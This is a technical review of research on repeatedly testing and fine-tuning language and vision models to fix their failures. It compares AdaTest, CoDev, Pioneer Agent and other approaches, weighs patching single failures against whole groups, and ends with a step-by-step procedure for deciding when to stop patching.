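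They then ran each patched model on the full CheckList suites. A topic counted as failing if the model got more than 20% of its cases wrong. Before any patch, 22 of the 53 duplicate-question topics and 11 of the 39 sentiment topics were failing. A patch "fixed" a topic if it brought the failure rate below 20% and "broke" one if it pushed the rate above 20%. Changes counted only if they were statistically significant over three training runs, after a correction for testing so many topics.

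In the vast majority of cases, AdaTest data fixed the topics it covered and some others without breaking any. Template data often broke other topics, and patches with up to 500 template cases gave similar results. The table shows percent accuracy after training on all six topics. PAWS and DynaSent come from other groups. PAWS contains sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, and DynaSent contains difficult sentiment sentences.

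| Test set | No patch | Template data | AdaTest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, original task | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| PAWS | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment, original task | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| DynaSent | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

Both duplicate-question patches lost just under a point on the original task but had opposite effects on PAWS, so a developer who checked only original-task accuracy could not have told them apart. The AdaTest patch scored 53.8% on PAWS, barely better than chance, so it left most of the problem there unsolved.

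More labels did not make up for poorly targeted cases. Ribeiro and Lundberg also tried thousands of labeled sentences from Polyjuice, a tool that produces "counterfactuals" by making small changes to existing text. This patch fixed two duplicate-question topics, broke one and lowered PAWS accuracy to 37.8%. The AdaTest patch, with about 250 labels, fixed 11 topics and broke none.

AdaTest's cases differ from template cases in that GPT-3 wrote them, the selection favoured failures, and they came from several rounds. To test whether the rounds mattered, Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned models on only the first round's cases. This also tended to cause failures on other topics, although the cases were more varied than CheckList's. The result supports repeated testing, but the first round also had fewer cases than the full set. A better control would use as many GPT-3 cases as the full set, all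 from a single round.

The paper doesn't say who ran the loop for this comparison. One of the researchers would probably have known the scoring suite well, since Ribeiro helped write it, and might have steered the search towards abilities it tests. A less experienced user might also have stopped earlier, because the decision to stop depended on how hard it felt to find more failures. But the template patches had an advantage on the CheckList suite, because their training cases came from it. The PAWS and DynaSent results are also harder to explain by knowledge of CheckList.

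The 20% threshold also hides some changes, since a topic whose failure rate rises from 1% to 19% doesn't count as broken. Ribeiro and Lundberg report that using other thresholds, such as 10%, didn't change which kind of data did better.

#### A team that had already tried to fix its model

In a case study, a team at a large software company was building a model to find tasks, such as "I will run the experiment tomorrow", in emails and meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList to find bugs and GPT-3 to write training data to fix them. Two members then tested the model with AdaTest for an hour and found failures they thought they had fixed, such as treating "John will wait for the decision" as a task.

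One team member spent about three hours on the debugging loop. The model had been missing tasks in the passive voice, such as "the experiment will be run next week". After a patch for these, it also labeled "the event will be attended by the dean" as a task, and the next round corrected that. Ribeiro and Lundberg measured the models' F1 scores on two new datasets from sources the team hadn't used for training.

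| Model | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without added data | 51.4 | 54.4 |
| With the team's earlier GPT-3 data | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| With AdaTest data | 77.3 | 76.5 |

Because the datasets were new, this is good evidence that the model improved beyond the test cases. It is weaker evidence that AdaTest caused all of the difference, since the team member who used it had already learned a lot about the model's failures.

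### One round can be enough

In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fixed many failures in an image classifier with a single round of fine-tuning. People used a search tool similar to AdaTest to find 30 kinds of image that the model often got wrong. One was lemons next to tea, which the model often labeled "consommé". The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 20 images of each kind.

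Accuracy on new images of the same kinds rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. It also rose from 76.7% to 90.6% on images from Google, which had not supplied the training images. Accuracy on the original task, ImageNet, stayed at 88.4%. To check for overcorrection, the researchers tested 19 control topics where the opposite mistake was likely, including actual consommé. Accuracy on these rose from 91.3% to 91.9%.

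So a first patch doesn't have to break something else. However, fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary images from the same six categories raised accuracy to 82.5%, so about half of the main gain didn't depend on finding failures. Gao and colleagues also warn that smaller models may forget more when fine-tuned this way. Their control topics are easy to copy in a text suite.

### Patches that interfere with each other

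A developer who patches topics one after another also has to recheck the earlier ones. RESCUE's repairs of mathematical errors mostly survived later repairs, but *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) found more serious interference between AdaTest's patches. It also found about five more kinds of bug in each of the six duplicate-question topics that AdaTest had "fixed", so a topic was not necessarily finished when new failures became hard to find.

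A small example from the paper shows how two sets of correct training data can interfere. A model multiplies each of three input numbers by a weight and adds the results. Of all the weights that fit its training data, it uses those with the smallest sum of squares.

- One topic has the training case (1, 1, 0) with the right answer 2. Training on this alone gives the weights (1, 1, 0), which correctly give 0 for another input in the topic, (0, 0, 1).
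- The original data has the case (0, 1, 1), also with the answer 2. Training on both cases gives the weights (2/3, 4/3, 2/3). Both training cases are still right, but the answer for (0, 0, 1) is now 2/3.
- Adding (0, 0, 1) to the training data with the answer 0 gives the weights (0, 2, 0), which get all three inputs right.

The topic's labels were all correct, but its data didn't specify that the third number should have no effect. Khani and Ribeiro's tool, CoDev, looks for such gaps by training a small "local" model on each topic alongside the "global" model that handles everything. GPT-3 writes new cases, and the user labels those on which the two models disagree. Each label corrects whichever model was wrong, and the process repeats until the models no longer disagree. After adding a topic, the tool checks the global model against the local models for all earlier topics.

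To measure interference, Khani and Ribeiro took two pairs of topics that AdaTest had already patched. For each pair, they trained one model on the first topic alone and another on both topics. They then generated new cases of the first topic and labeled 50 on which the two models disagreed. A case is "broken" if adding the second topic turned a right answer into a wrong one.

| First topic | Added topic | Result | AdaTest data | CoDev data |
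|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word means the same as "not" plus its opposite | An extra modifier changes the question | Broken | 24 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| | | Fixed | 2 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| A word means the same as its synonym | "Less" plus a word means "more" plus its opposite | Broken | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| | | Fixed | 18 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

These figures are shares of the disagreements, so 24 of 50 doesn't mean the second patch broke half of the first topic. Cases counted as neither broken nor fixed were invalid, off-topic or unclear. Of the 26 clear cases for AdaTest in the first pair, 24 changed for the worse, compared with 7 of 12 for CoDev. Khani and Ribeiro don't report how often the models disagreed, so the total damage is unknown. CoDev also started with AdaTest's data and added to it, so some of its advantage may come from having more labels.

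Another experiment tested whether new rounds can correct a bias in the first cases. These were product reviews, and all those that mentioned "battery life" were positive while all those that mentioned "my skin" were negative. The researchers then added 50 cases, either by sampling at random from the same biased reviews or by running five rounds of CoDev with a stronger model in place of the user.

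| Training data | Reviews with the same bias | All reviews on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Before adding cases | 86.7% | 82.6% |
| Random biased reviews | 98.6% | 80.7% |
| CoDev's cases | 94.9% | 94.5% |

Random collection looked better on test data with the same bias but made the model slightly worse on the whole topic. CoDev's search led GPT-3 to write reviews without the bias, because the local and global models disagreed on them.

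### When further rounds stop helping

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole cycle for small models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 directing each step. The system receives a deployed model and a log of right and wrong answers. It groups the failures by likely cause, sets aside those that training can't fix, and writes new inputs to confirm the remaining weaknesses. The training data combines corrected failures, similar inputs with different right answers, and some of the model's earlier training data.

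Each round retrains from the base model, so a bad round has no lasting effect on later ones. By default, the system accepts a new version if it gets at least 96% of the collected failures right and breaks no more than two previously correct answers. The same limit of two applies on the previous version's evaluation set. If a round lowers the score, the system returns to the previous version.

In one test, a small model sorted 2,999 user requests into 30 categories and got 453 wrong. The first patch used 1,254 training examples, corrected 450 of the 453 failures (99.3%) and kept 197 of 198 previously correct answers. One of the three remaining failures had a wrong label. The system added 17 examples to fix the other two, but the score fell to 98.5%, so it went back to the first patch.

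The model scored 99.3% on failures whose corrected versions were in its training data, so the score isn't evidence of transfer. The paper's summary puts it next to 84.9%, the original model's accuracy on all the requests, but the two figures come from different sets. The drop to 98.5% is about four cases. Training the same model again with another random seed might change that many answers, so the 17 examples may not have caused the drop. Going back to the earlier model was still sensible, because there was almost nothing left to gain.

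Atreja and colleagues report that scores typically rise for two to four rounds and then fall as the model overfits to increasingly narrow data. Some of their runs peaked later. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 48.1% on science questions after one round and 72.6% after six, and did not match that score in five further rounds. A run on school mathematics also peaked in the sixth of ten rounds. Both runs trained a model for a new task instead of repairing a deployed one, so the best number of rounds for a patch may differ.

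More training could not fix every failure:

- **Missing knowledge:** On trivia questions, the system attributed 89% of the 3-billion-parameter model's failures to facts it didn't know. Its score levelled off at 48.6%.
- **Bad inputs:** Of 100 failures on mathematics questions, 17 had problems such as false premises or attempts to manipulate the model. The system left them out of training.
- **Causes outside the model:** Some failures came from wrong labels or badly written prompts.

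Repeated patching can do steady harm when harmful examples stay in the data. Atreja and colleagues simulated three batches of user traffic, each with more harmful examples than the last. A Qwen3-8B model that trained on everything fell from 71.6% to 64.7% on mathematics questions, while Pioneer Agent's version rose from 75.9% to 81.2%. Pioneer Agent's score could not have fallen, because the system kept the old version whenever a new one scored lower. In a separate comparison where every training example had the right answer, Pioneer Agent scored only one point higher than training on clean data alone (72.2% against 71.2%). Much of its benefit in the simulation therefore probably came from leaving out bad examples.

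### Patching single failures or whole groups

In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should stop relying on patches for individual failures. Their main example is one company's driving software. After a fatal crash into a parked fire truck in 2023, the company's software knocked down child-sized dummies near a parked school bus in 2025. They think the company fixed the fire-truck case without teaching the software to stop for public service vehicles in general. Their only evidence that the fire-truck case was fixed is that they know of no further reports of such crashes.

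They propose mapping each failure onto a "test space", a structured list of the conditions that a system should handle, and then repairing the whole condition. They don't build or test such a system, but they support their argument with a mathematical model of how many rounds each approach needs.

Suppose a model fails M scenarios, divided into K groups of equal size. In each round, one of the M scenarios appears at random. If the model still fails it, the developer tries to fix either that scenario, which succeeds with probability p_R, or its whole group, which succeeds with a lower probability p_P.

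With single fixes, if r scenarios remain, the chance of fixing one in the next round is (r/M) × p_R, so the average wait is M/(r × p_R) rounds. Adding up the waits until none remain gives

expected rounds with single fixes = (M/p_R) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M).

The same reasoning for groups gives

expected rounds with group fixes = (K/p_P) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

With 1,000 scenarios in 50 groups, and success rates of 0.8 for single fixes and 0.4 for group fixes, correcting every scenario takes about 9,360 rounds with single fixes and about 560 with group fixes. Most of the difference comes from waiting for the last few scenarios to appear. Single fixes correct the first 500 scenarios in about 870 rounds, but the last one alone takes 1,250 on average.

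Group fixes need fewer rounds, or the same number, whenever

p_P/p_R ≥ K(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) / [M(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)].

The right side is about 0.03 in this example, so group fixes would need fewer rounds even if only 2.5% of them succeeded.

Chang and colleagues also calculate the expected backlog after t rounds, meaning the scenarios that users have already run into and the developer hasn't fixed:

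single fixes: M[(1 − p_R/M)^t − (1 − 1/M)^t]

group fixes: M[(1 − p_P/K)^t − (1 − p_P/K − (1 − p_P)/M)^t].

After 100 rounds, the backlog in the example is about 18 scenarios with single fixes and 26 with group fixes, because group fixes fail more often. After 1,000 rounds, the backlog is about 81 with single fixes and less than one with group fixes.

#### What if a group fix reaches only part of the group?

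The model assumes perfect transfer within a group, meaning that a successful fix corrects every scenario in the group, including unseen ones. Experiments on transfer give much less consistent results. Luz de Araujo and Roth's patches, for example, helped a lot on held-out sentiment functionalities but hardly at all on held-out classes of duplicate questions. Khani and Ribeiro found about five more kinds of bug in each "fixed" topic, which suggests that what looks like one group can be several smaller ones.

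If each group of 20 is really five smaller groups, and a fix works only within one of them, K in the same formula rises from 50 to 250.

| Type of fix | Scenarios corrected by each successful fix | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Group fix, success rate 0.4 | 20 | 560 |
| Group fix, success rate 0.4 | 4 | 3,810 |
| Group fix, success rate 0.4 | 1 | 18,710 |
| Single fix, success rate 0.8 | 1 | 9,360 |

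Group fixes need fewer rounds as long as each successful one corrects about two scenarios, so the argument holds even if transfer is quite weak. But a group fix probably takes more work per round. AdaTest needed about three or four rounds of testing and training per topic. If a group fix takes three times as much work as a single fix and corrects only four scenarios when it succeeds, single fixes take less work overall.

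The model also leaves out regressions. Chang and colleagues say that this simplification affects both approaches equally, but a patch for a whole group probably changes more answers than a patch for one case. The immigration patch was meant to fix a group, and it caused new errors on negative sentences about immigration.

#### The case for single fixes

Chang and colleagues accept that single fixes are quick, fit the way companies respond to incidents, and suit urgent failures. Single fixes also make sense when the possible failures are few or have little in common. For goals too vague to divide into conditions in advance, such as making a meme that goes viral, user feedback may be the best guide.

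Another advantage of single fixes is that users report common failures first. In the model, all scenarios are equally frequent, and the measure is the number of rounds until the last one is fixed. In real use, a few scenarios may cause most of the harm, and fixing those early would remove most of it even if hundreds of rare failures remained. Single fixes are less attractive when a rare failure can kill someone, as in driving.

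Rounds can also be cheap. Atreja and colleagues estimate that their run on the 30-category model took an hour and cost $3.48. But Chang and colleagues argue, in effect, that computing is only part of the cost, since people still have to investigate failures, label data and approve releases. A developer can combine the approaches by fixing an urgent failure immediately, then searching for related failures before the next regular patch.

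### When to stop and what to save for last

One reason to stop patching is that the gains shrink. In *RePair* (2026), a system for matching images with captions improved with every round of training on newly found failures, but by less each time. The paper recommends stopping when the gain falls below a chosen threshold. That threshold should be larger than the difference between two runs of the same patch with different random seeds, or the developer may keep going because of a gain that was due to chance.

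The remaining failures can also indicate when to stop. In a small trial of CoDev, four users worked through five to seven rounds each. The remaining disagreements grew more ambiguous until the users could no longer decide on the right answer. Labeling more cases like these would mostly add noise.

The developer also needs a suite that was not used in these decisions. Choosing the version that scores best on a suite inflates that version's score, even if no version was trained on the suite. Suppose ten rounds produce ten versions, each 90% accurate, and the developer tests each one on 500 cases. If their errors were independent, the best version would score about 92% on average by chance. The versions usually share many errors, which makes the effect smaller, but a fresh suite avoids it.

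A practical procedure is:

1. **Reserve a suite before the first patch.** It should preferably come from another group. Nobody working on the patch should read its cases or see its scores. A carefully handwritten suite is a good choice because it is expensive to replace, while a tool like AdaTest can quickly generate new tests for use during the rounds.
2. **Build a working set for the rounds.** It should include original-task data, held-out cases for every topic already patched, and control topics where overcorrection would show.
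3. **Patch one group of related failures.** The training data should include similar cases with different right answers, some original data, and the cases from earlier patches.
4. **Search again near the patch, then run the whole working set.** If the new version has more regressions than a repeat run would explain, return to the previous version and change the training data.
5. **Stop when another round is unlikely to help.** This may be because two rounds in a row bring no clear gain, or because the remaining failures are ambiguous, mislabeled or beyond the model's ability.
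6. **Run the reserved suite once.** Test both the unpatched model and the final version, and report the results for each functionality.

If the final result is disappointing, the developer can use the reserved suite's failures for another patch. That suite then becomes part of the working set, so the next final test needs a new one.
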